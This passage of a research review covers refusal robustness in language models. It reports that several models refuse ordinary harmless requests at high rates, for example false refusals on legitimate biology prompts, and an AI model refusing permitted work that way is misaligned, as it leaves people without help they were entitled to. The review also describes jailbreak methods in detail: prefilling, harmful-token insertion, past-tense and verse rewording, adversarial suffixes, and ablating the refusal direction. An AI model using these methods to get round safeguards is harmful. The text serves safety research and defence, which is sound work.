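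Park and Kim (2026) report a similar weakness in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*. Injecting a few tokens at any step of an answer can substantially change how safely the model continues. They also measured how closely a model's internal activations matched its refusal directions, and found that this did not predict how well the model withstood injections. Measuring activations at one moment is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the model writes after a disturbance. To address the weakness, they trained on answers with simulated disturbances in the middle, which also improved resistance to attacks on the opening tokens.

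### Training on the worst position

The third row of the table comes from a method that Lyu and colleagues adapted from adversarial training, in which a model practises on the inputs that currently cause it the most trouble. For each triplet, they chose 32 random positions in the refusal and inserted the first 50 tokens of the harmful answer at each. They then scored every resulting partial answer s:

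Φ(s) = H(s) − R(s)

H is the average log-probability per token of the harmful answer's actual continuation. R is the same average for whichever of four short stock refusals is most likely under the model. A high score means the model can easily continue the harmful answer and is unlikely to return to refusing.

Suppose that at one position H is −1.0 and R is −3.0, so the score is 2.0. At another, H is −1.2 and R is −2.0, so the score is 0.8. The method selects the first position and trains the model to write the whole refusal from there. The scores change as the model learns, so a different position may score highest the next time the same triplet comes up. Half of each training batch consisted of harmless instructions.

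This training reduced the success rate of insertions to between 2.7% and 5.9% on Llama 2. On newer models, with 100 harmful tokens inserted, the rate was 10.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 35.3% after recovery training on openings, and 6.6% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 24.8%.

The results for prefilling were mixed. On Gemma 2, a 25-token prefill succeeded on 13.8% of requests after insertion training and 7.1% after training on openings. A prefill is a special case of insertion, placed at the very start of the answer, and random positions in a long refusal seldom fall there. Training on a mixture of both kinds of example might give better protection.

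On 200 requests from another benchmark, the method reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes from 34.5% for the original Llama 2 model to 2.5%. This looks better than the result of Qi and colleagues, but the two studies used different requests and judges. Lyu and colleagues did not compare their method with training on insertion positions chosen purely at random, so it is unclear how much the scoring contributes. They also did not measure usefulness or over-refusal. They present the method as a first implementation of an idea rather than a finished defence.

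### Restarting the model's turn

Zhang and colleagues use the chat template instead of changing the model's weights. In training, refusals come directly after the fixed markers that open the model's turn, so the model is most likely to refuse at that point. They insert these markers again partway through an answer. The harmful text stays in the context, but the model now predicts the start of a new answer instead of continuing the current sentence.

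They built two defences on this effect. The first, which they call rethinking, needs no training. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the markers and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If this text contains a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. With checks every 100 tokens, the model generates at most 20% more tokens.

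The other defence uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the model's internal numbers by learned weights and adds them up. It does this at the inserted markers and stops the answer if the total indicates harm. To train it, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal numbers from 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, every 25 tokens up to 500 tokens into each answer.

Across several model families, the probe classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. Probes that read the answer's last token did worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, as answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at the inserted markers but harder at the last token. A marker that ends a turn or opens a new one may cause the model to summarize the conversation so far, while the model uses an ordinary token mainly to predict the next word.

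The next table compares defences for Gemma 2 9B after a 500-token harmful prefill. The ranges cover four collections of harmful requests. The last column gives false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

| Defence | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
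| Asking the model if its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Inserted markers, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Inserted markers, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

In the last column, the first two figures measure the model's own refusals and the other four measure alarms from the added check. The probe's 0.4% therefore means that it adds few false alarms to the refusals Gemma already makes, not that it lowers Gemma's over-refusal from 14.0%.

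How well rethinking works depends on how well the underlying model refuses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. With rethinking, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after a 500-token prefill. Rethinking worked less well on a small DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker alignment, but the probe still caught nearly everything.

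The probe also helped against attacks in the prompt, reducing the success rate of four such attacks on Gemma 2 from above 50% to 2%. Recovery training made almost no difference to one of them, AutoDAN, which succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also hurt the probe much less than it hurt the recovery-trained model. After 50 training steps, that model's refusal rate at 100 tokens had fallen from 90% to 10%, whereas the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps.

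Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an innate sense of harmfulness, which the markers unlock. Rethinking supports this fairly well, because the refusals come from the model itself. The probe is weaker evidence, because it was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Any model that can follow a text probably represents whether the text is about making weapons, even if the model has never learned to refuse, and a probe could pick up that information.

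In either version, the defence leaves the model's alignment as shallow as before and applies it repeatedly. Some harmful text can reach the user before the next check, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checks off. The probe also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of hosted services usually lack. For operators who have that access, each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the answer is, while a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check a 10,000-token answer.

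### Assessing the request first

Reasoning models can assess a request before answering, and developers can train them to do so every time. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) started by fine-tuning models on 100 harmful prompts. Each example contained reasoning to assess the request and explain why it was harmful, followed by an answer with a refusal and a safe alternative.

During the reinforcement learning that followed, GPT-4o gave the model's responses to harmful prompts four scores: whether the reasoning included a safety assessment, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content, whether they agreed with each other, and whether the answer gave useful advice. Grading the reasoning as well as the answer addresses a problem Struppek and colleagues observed, in which harmful reasoning is followed by a refusal.

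Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics and coding. To limit this, Sun and colleagues compute one gradient for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning ability, g_r. If the product g_s · g_r is negative, the two conflict, and the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

corrected g_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) · g_r

For example, if g_s is (−1, 2) and g_r is (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 2). The safety update then no longer impairs reasoning, as long as the training steps are small.

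On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, the share of safe responses to a set of jailbreak prompts rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Average performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. The researchers also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On a benchmark that grades reasoning and answers separately, its share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the score for its reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%.

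Over-refusal was the main drawback. On three sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% on average before safety training and 47.7% after. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The reduced rate is still nearly five times that of the original model, though Sun and colleagues describe over-refusal as minimal, and a rival method refused more, at 35.0%.

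The model's safety assessment may also give an attacker a new target, as suggested by experiments with a faked safety check in GPT-OSS 120B and overwritten decisions in *ShallowDefend*. In their main jailbreak tests, Sun and colleagues changed the request but let the model write its own assessment, so the tests do not show how the model would behave if someone else wrote it.

### Lowering the probability of harmful text throughout

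In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) kept the standard DPO loss but presented the training pairs in order of difficulty. They trained versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Yi 1.5 (8 or 9 billion parameters each) from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals. The experiment therefore compares ways of teaching refusal almost from scratch.

To rate a pair's difficulty, they let the untrained model answer the request and compared the result with the safe and unsafe answers in the pair. A separate program converted each answer into a list of numbers, and the score was a difference of cosine similarities:

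m = cos(own answer, safe answer) − cos(own answer, unsafe answer)

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, m is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy, because the model already answers more like the safe example. If they are 0.4 and 0.9, m is −0.5 and the pair is hard. Training ran in three stages from easy to hard, and harder pairs were added gradually within each stage. After each stage, the current model became the new reference model in the DPO loss.

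The rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks averaged 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for standard DPO. Scores on two tests of general ability changed by about three points at most, and over-refusal stayed near zero. Prefilling became less successful on all three models:

| Model | Prefilling success, standard DPO | Prefilling success, curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
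| Yi 1.5 9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

To find out how far into an answer the training reached, Kumar and colleagues measured the suppression of each token in 200 unsafe answers:

δ(t) = ln π_unaligned(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − ln π_aligned(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

A value of 0 means that training left the token's probability unchanged, and a positive value means that the token became less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO, equivalent to dividing a typical token's probability by about 27. With the curriculum, it was 9.0, equivalent to dividing by about 8,100.

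Kumar and colleagues think this explains the improved resistance to prefilling. The two go together in their results, but only loosely. Standard DPO had already made late harmful tokens 27 times less likely, yet prefilling still succeeded on 34% to 60% of requests. The curriculum made those tokens thousands of times less likely, but prefilling still succeeded on 15% to 29%.

One likely reason is that DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected answers in its training data, and the 200 test answers came from the same dataset. A model can learn to avoid their wording and still express the same content in other words. The changing reference model may also inflate the measure. Each stage penalises only movement away from the previous stage's model, so the final model can end up much further from the original model.

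### Does a high KL divergence deep in an answer show robustness?

Qi and colleagues found that recovery training greatly increased the model's KL divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful answers, and they took this as a sign of deeper alignment. But KL divergence measures only how much the predictions have changed, and a larger change doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

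Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the base model gives one harmful continuation a probability of 0.8, a differently worded harmful continuation 0.1, and a refusal 0.1. Training might produce either of two models:

| | First harmful wording | Second harmful wording | Refusal | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.46 |
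| Model B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.46 |

Model A and Model B diverge equally from the base model, but Model A will probably refuse, while Model B has only changed its wording. Fine-tuning a model to write in verse could also produce a high divergence throughout a harmful answer.

A low divergence can be misleading too. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off to refuse, and training raises this to 2%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence at each position is only about 0.04. But over 100 tokens, the chance of breaking off at least once rises from about 10% to 87%. A graph of the divergence at each position would stay close to zero, even though the model had become far more likely to recover.

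A more direct measure is the probability that a model returns to a refusal within a set number of tokens, starting from many different partial answers. The 50-token test of Lyu and colleagues is a rough version of this, and judging the whole continuation would improve it. The result would still depend on the choice of partial answers. Recovery training looked almost fully effective when the answer began with 25 harmful tokens, but much less effective when the same number followed a partial refusal.

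## Refusals that depend on wording and chat formatting

Prefilling and insertion change the answer, but a model can also fail because of how the user phrases the request. A model that judged requests only by surface features would refuse harmless requests that look harmful and answer harmful ones that look harmless. Researchers have found both mistakes, although other experiments show that models also respond to a request's meaning.

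### Harmless requests with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or steal a car in a video game, that share vocabulary with harmful ones. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, which change as few words as possible, to expose models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

They labelled the responses by hand. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. The basic version of Mistral 7B refused almost no harmless questions, but it also complied with the most harmful ones.

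Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", which means being too sensitive to certain words or phrases. But the models often seemed to understand the questions. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed violence or crime in a safe setting such as a game, even though it mostly recognised the setting. When a question used a figure of speech, it often refused the literal meaning and then answered the intended one.

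The questions in XSTest differ in topic and phrasing, so they cannot isolate the effect of a single word. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) changed one word at a time in prompts for eight open models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Each model answered each prompt ten times. When they added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful requests that all eight models had previously answered, refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. Qwen 3.5 4B refused more often with the added word, even though it could usually identify that word as out of place in a separate chat.

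Adding a word to a prompt may change what the user appears to be asking for. When the researchers attached the most alarming words to harmless prompts, the models treated the added word as part of the request in nearly all the resulting refusals. Replacing a word with a synonym is a fairer test of the effect of wording. In harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, replacing one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

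Over-refusal remains common in much larger models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. The false refusal rate on legitimate research prompts rose from 32.9% before Opus 4.7 to 76.6% with it, while detection of potentially dangerous requests had already reached 100%. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 coding items but only 11 of 334 involving games. Neither result shows that particular words were responsible. In *GlobeBench*, the provider's service ended the responses, so the refusals may not have come from the model's alignment.

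### Harmful requests in another tense or style

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned 100 harmful requests into questions about how people had done the same things in the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request up to 20 times, and the attack succeeded if any version produced a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the success rates according to GPT-4:

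| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. Changing the tense also changes the request somewhat, because a question about history can have a general answer of little use to an attacker. Under a second judge that required specific harmful details, the success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude. The reasoning model o1-preview often gave only general answers, even when GPT-4 judged the attack successful.

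The attack worked on most models for nearly all requests about hacking and fraud, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more telltale words, which remain when the tense changes.

Newer models have not clearly overcome this weakness. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found that past-tense requests succeeded 84.4% of the time across GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. GPT-5.1's share of safe responses fell from 45.8% in the present tense to 15.8% in the past tense. But the present-tense requests succeeded more than half the time, whereas direct requests almost always failed in the 2024 study. The future tense made attacks more successful in the 2024 study but less successful in the 2025 one. We therefore can't tell from these results whether models have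 improved, although both studies found that models responded less safely to the past tense than to the present.

Changing the style of a request can have a similar effect. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty hand-crafted poems containing harmful requests drew unsafe responses 62% of the time on average. To check whether this depended on skilful writing, the researchers had another model turn 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse. These succeeded about 43% of the time, well above the rate for the prose versions. Three models judged the responses, and people checked a sample. However, the judges could count a response as unsafe merely because it engaged compliantly with a harmful request, so some successes may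 have contained little dangerous information.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took harmful prompts that models tended to refuse and replaced the most alarming word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, but a separate classifier found that harmful responses rose by at most 4 points. For a quarter of the prompts, no synonym could keep the meaning without the association with harm.

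The evidence is mixed on whether refusals carry over between languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which refusal training in English worked in other languages too. But *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) reports different safety outcomes when attackers translate a request, or spread it over several turns or images, without changing its meaning.

### Safety decisions at the chat template

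In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that models rely too heavily on the chat template tokens after the user's message when deciding whether to refuse. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. They studied six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and compared the attention heads at the last position before the answer. With harmful requests, many heads paid less attention to the request and more to the template. Attention alone doesn't prove that the template affects the decision, so they also changed the information that the heads receive:

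1. They ran the model on both requests and recorded the values, the lists of numbers that attention heads read from each position.
2. They ran the harmful request again, replacing the values at the template positions with those from the harmless request. In a separate run, they replaced the values at the positions of the request instead.
3. They measured the change in a compliance score m, which a linear probe computes from the model's internal numbers at the last position.
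4. They began with the attention heads that had the most influence on this score and gradually included more.

The effect can be expressed as a share of the gap between the two requests:

effect = [m(harmful, with replaced values) − m(harmful)] / [m(harmless) − m(harmful)]

If the harmful request scores −4, the harmless one 4, and the harmful request with replaced values 2, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Replacing the template values in a few heads had a large effect, while replacing the values at the request's positions had much less effect in most of the models, even when the researchers included many heads.

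The models still use the request. The template tokens come after it, so attention heads can gather information about it at the template's positions. When the researchers replaced only the values at the request's positions, the template still held a summary of the harmful request. The experiment therefore shows where the model reads the information it uses to decide whether to refuse, but not whether that information concerns harm or vocabulary.

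The word experiments suggest that vocabulary affects refusal at the template tokens. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the change that an alarming word caused at the last template tokens predicted refusal much better than the change at the word's own position, which barely predicted it. Across the eight models, reversing the average change at the template tokens removed 41% to 92% of the extra refusals caused by an added word.

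Leong and colleagues next replaced template values throughout each response. The models then complied with harmful requests about as often as under three established jailbreaks, and sometimes more often. This attack requires white-box access, but attacks through the prompt may disrupt the same process. In Llama 3 8B, successful jailbreaks weakened the internal signs at the template positions that a request was harmful. When a jailbreak failed, these signs grew through the middle layers until they were about as strong as for an ordinary harmful request.

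As a remedy, the researchers moved the safety check into the answer. They took a probe d that detects harm at a template position and applied it to the residual stream x at each token of the answer. If the result exceeded a threshold λ, they pushed the model towards refusal:

x ← x + α · d, if x · d > λ

Here α controls the strength of the push. The method reduced the success of all three attacks on Gemma 2 9B, and of the two that had worked on Llama 3 8B:

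| Attack | Gemma 2, before | Gemma 2, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a fixed jailbreak prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AmpleGCG, generated suffixes | 62.3% | 5.7% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting by another model | 94.3% | 11.9% | 56.6% | 16.2% |

Leong and colleagues present this as a proof of concept because the model still relies on the template. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues instead used that reliance by inserting template tokens partway through an answer.

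If refusal depends on template tokens, changing the template should affect it. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that fine-tuned models were generally safer with chat-style templates than with plain-text ones. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested a method for repairing safety after harmful fine-tuning of Llama 2. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time when the defender used the same chat template as the attacker, but 46.3% when the defender used plain text. A template also marks the text as an assistant's reply, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the tokens the model uses to detect harm.

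### Narrow training as an explanation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model learns to understand requests in many forms during pretraining, but that its refusal examples cover only some of them. In their account, refusal generalises to a new form if the model represents it much like a form in those examples. They suggest that this happens between languages, but that the past and present tenses have more distinct representations.

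Narrow training could also explain over-refusal. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 harmful training requests contain an alarming word, as do 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. A model that refused whenever it saw such a word would be right 97% of the time, with errors on the 50 harmful requests it answered and the 10 harmless ones it refused. Further training on similar examples would do little to correct the rule, because it already works for almost all of them.

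Ordinary phrases can also mislead a model into refusing. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), GPT-4o removed the explicitly harmful words from training requests and kept the rest. In the tested models' internal representations, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these stripped requests than harmless requests that they answered. This is a correlation, but the deletion experiments by Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita also suggest that ordinary wording contributes to refusals. Deleting phrases such as "what steps" from a group of over-refused harmless prompts lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points.

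But the rule in the example is too simple to describe real models. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts with and without alarming words. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused every harmful prompt, with or without those words. It refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without. The two harmless groups came from different collections, so vocabulary may account for only part of the difference. SmolLM2, a model of similar size, did not refuse every harmful prompt, so any effect of vocabulary on those refusals could be measured. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless prompts with such words.

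Kwon trained a probe on the Qwen model's internal activations. It gave harmful prompts an average score of 0.98 out of 1, whether or not they contained alarming words, and gave harmless prompts with alarming words an average of 0.23. The activations therefore distinguished harm from alarming vocabulary. But the probe's average fell to 0.49 on the harmful questions from XSTest, which are written in a different style, so the signal it detected still depended somewhat on phrasing.

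Experiments on newer models also suggest that meaning matters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote the requested output in 265 refused prompts. The models always answered 263 of the new versions, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference, so the topic alone is unlikely to have caused the refusals. Together, the experiments suggest that models usually refuse obviously harmful requests whatever their vocabulary, and that wording matters more in less obvious cases. Later experiments find signs of harm and of refusal at different token positions, which may help explain how a model can recognise that a request is harmless and still refuse it.

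Adding the missing form to the training data tests the explanation more directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these with different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on 50 other harmful requests:

| Share of refusals in training | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
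|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Refusal carried over to new requests in the past tense, as the explanation predicts. The increase in over-refusal suggests that the model also became more cautious in general. The over-refusal test did not specifically include harmless questions about the past, so the model may partly have learned to treat the past tense as a reason to refuse. The experiment also did not show whether past-tense training helps with other unfamiliar forms, such as verse.

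The wording of the refusals also affects what a model learns. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced one stock refusal in the training data with 15 different phrasings while keeping the explanation that followed. The resulting models answered more harmless requests that looked harmful. Removing the refusal statements and keeping only the explanations reduced over-refusal further.

Developers can also rewrite a request before it reaches the model. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* proposes a guardrail that converts inputs into a form that is easier to assess for safety. The guardrail significantly increased refusals of harmful inputs without over-refusing harmless ones. This approach addresses the gap in training without requiring examples of every possible form, provided that the rewrite preserves the request's meaning.

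## One direction inside the model that controls refusal

Leong and colleagues found that models determine whether to refuse at the template tokens after the request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked at the same tokens for the internal signal for this decision. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they reported that one direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

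### Finding and testing the direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the request. For each layer and token position, they averaged the activations within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

This difference of means keeps what consistently separates the two groups, while the quirks of individual requests mostly cancel out. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (10, 5) and harmless ones (7, 1). Then r is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing it by 5 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length one.

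Every combination of layer and position yields a candidate direction. The researchers used a separate set of requests to choose the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusal. Adding it also had to cause refusal, and removing it had to leave predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from writing "I", the word that opens many refusals.

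The first causal test, directional ablation, removes the part of each activation x that lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If x is (14, 2), then r̂ · x is 0.6 · 14 + 0.8 · 2, or 10. The part of x along r̂ is 10 · (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8), and subtracting it leaves (8, −6). This new activation has a value of 0 along r̂ and keeps the part of x at right angles to r̂. The researchers did this at every layer and position so that no later layer could restore the signal.

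The second test adds r to the activations in one layer. In the example, this moves the harmless average of (7, 1) to the harmful average of (10, 5). If the direction merely accompanied refusal, neither test should have changed the models' behaviour. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, and addition tests whether it is enough to cause one.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced these refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

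Ablation uses no examples of harmful answers, so the models must already have been able to write the ones they gave. This is good evidence that safety training redistributes existing abilities.

### What remains after the direction is gone

Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by changing the models' weights, which has the same effect as ablation. They compared the results on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table gives attack success rates:

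| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The wording of the system prompts does not explain the difference between Llama 2 and Qwen. Llama 2's prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to the modified Qwen 7B and 14B, attacks still succeeded on 75.5% and 78.0% of requests. Across 12 system prompts, the success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

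Llama 2 could therefore still refuse without the direction if instructed to. It may have followed the system prompt as it would any other instruction, through a mechanism that ablation left intact. The direction seems necessary for a model's default refusals, but not for every refusal. In practice, the system prompt offers little protection, since anyone who can edit the weights can also leave it out.

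Other abilities hardly changed. Scores on most general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on school mathematics. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so some resemble requests that models learn to refuse.

A model that no longer refuses does not always give a harmful answer. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the modified Llama 3 70B explained that it is round. When asked for a bomb tutorial, Gemma 7B described a fizzing mixture of household ingredients. The researchers therefore measured refusal phrases and unsafe content separately.

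### How a suffix weakens the signal

Ablation requires white-box access, but text alone can also weaken the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B. They gave the model 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. They then measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the model's activation at the last position before the answer.

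The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The researchers then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix their attention shifted to the suffix, and they contributed less to the refusal direction.

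The suffix had changed the model's internal state before the answer began, so it did more than act as another kind of prefill. The evidence comes from one small model and one suffix.

### Choosing a neutral value

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, kept the single direction but objected to how ablation removes it. Ablation sets the value along the direction to 0, which assumes that 0 means "no refusal". In the two-number example, the harmless average has a value of 0.6 · 7 + 0.8 · 1 = 5, and the harmful average has a value of 10. Ablation moves both to 0, which is as far below the harmless average as the harmful average is above it, and ordinary text might never produce a value that low.

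Their alternative moves the activation to the harmless level first. If m is the average for harmless requests, then

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂ + (r̂ · m) r̂ + α r

With α at 0, the activation (14, 2) becomes (11, −2), whose value along r̂ is 5, the same as the harmless average. With α at 1, the value is 10, the same as the harmful average. This kind of function, a linear part plus a constant, is called affine.

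Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models. In Llama 3 8B, when they only added a multiple of r, refusal depended on the request as well as on the multiple. With the affine formula, a given α produced similar refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, especially when α was slightly below 0 or above 1. The affine edit's advantage was clearest in an RWKV model, which processes text recurrently instead of using attention heads. The model wrote nonsense under plain ablation but remained coherent under the affine edit.

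When a model writes nonsense after ablation, the edit may therefore have pushed its activations too far, so the nonsense does not prove that refusal is tied to the ability to write. The affine method did not give complete control over refusal either, possibly because the direction was imprecise or because some of the information lay elsewhere. The affine account corrects the direction's zero point, but it is not evidence against refusal having only one direction.

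### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disputed that only one direction controls refusal. They started with a random direction, rather than an average of activations, and adjusted it by gradient descent so that adding it would cause refusals, while removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. On average, removing a direction found this way lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less than removing the difference of means.

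They then searched for several directions b₁, b₂ and so on, all at right angles, such that every mixture of them would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, where no λ is negative

The mixtures form a cone. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, which includes (0.6, 0.8). Negative weights could reverse the effect, so the definition excludes them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 random directions from each cone, and more of them worked poorly in higher-dimensional cones, particularly in small models.

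Removing any one of several directions can stop refusal if refusal depends on their combined signal. Suppose a model refuses when its signals along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 10, and a harmful request contributes 6 to each. The total is 12, so the model refuses. Removing either signal lowers the total to 6, so it complies. If harmless requests contribute nothing, the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests is (6, 6), and removing that direction deletes both signals. In such a model, the single direction and the cone would describe the same mechanism. Having several directions would not make refusal more robust, because an attacker could choose which one to remove.

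Directions at right angles can influence each other, since later layers may compute one signal from another. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened another, at right angles to it, in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer examined.

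By adding this condition to the search, they found several directions that controlled refusal nearly independently. Each new direction tended to be less effective than those before it, but still worked much better than a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together increased the attack success rate. Once they removed four, the rate was higher than with the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers did not produce a similar increase. This is the strongest evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

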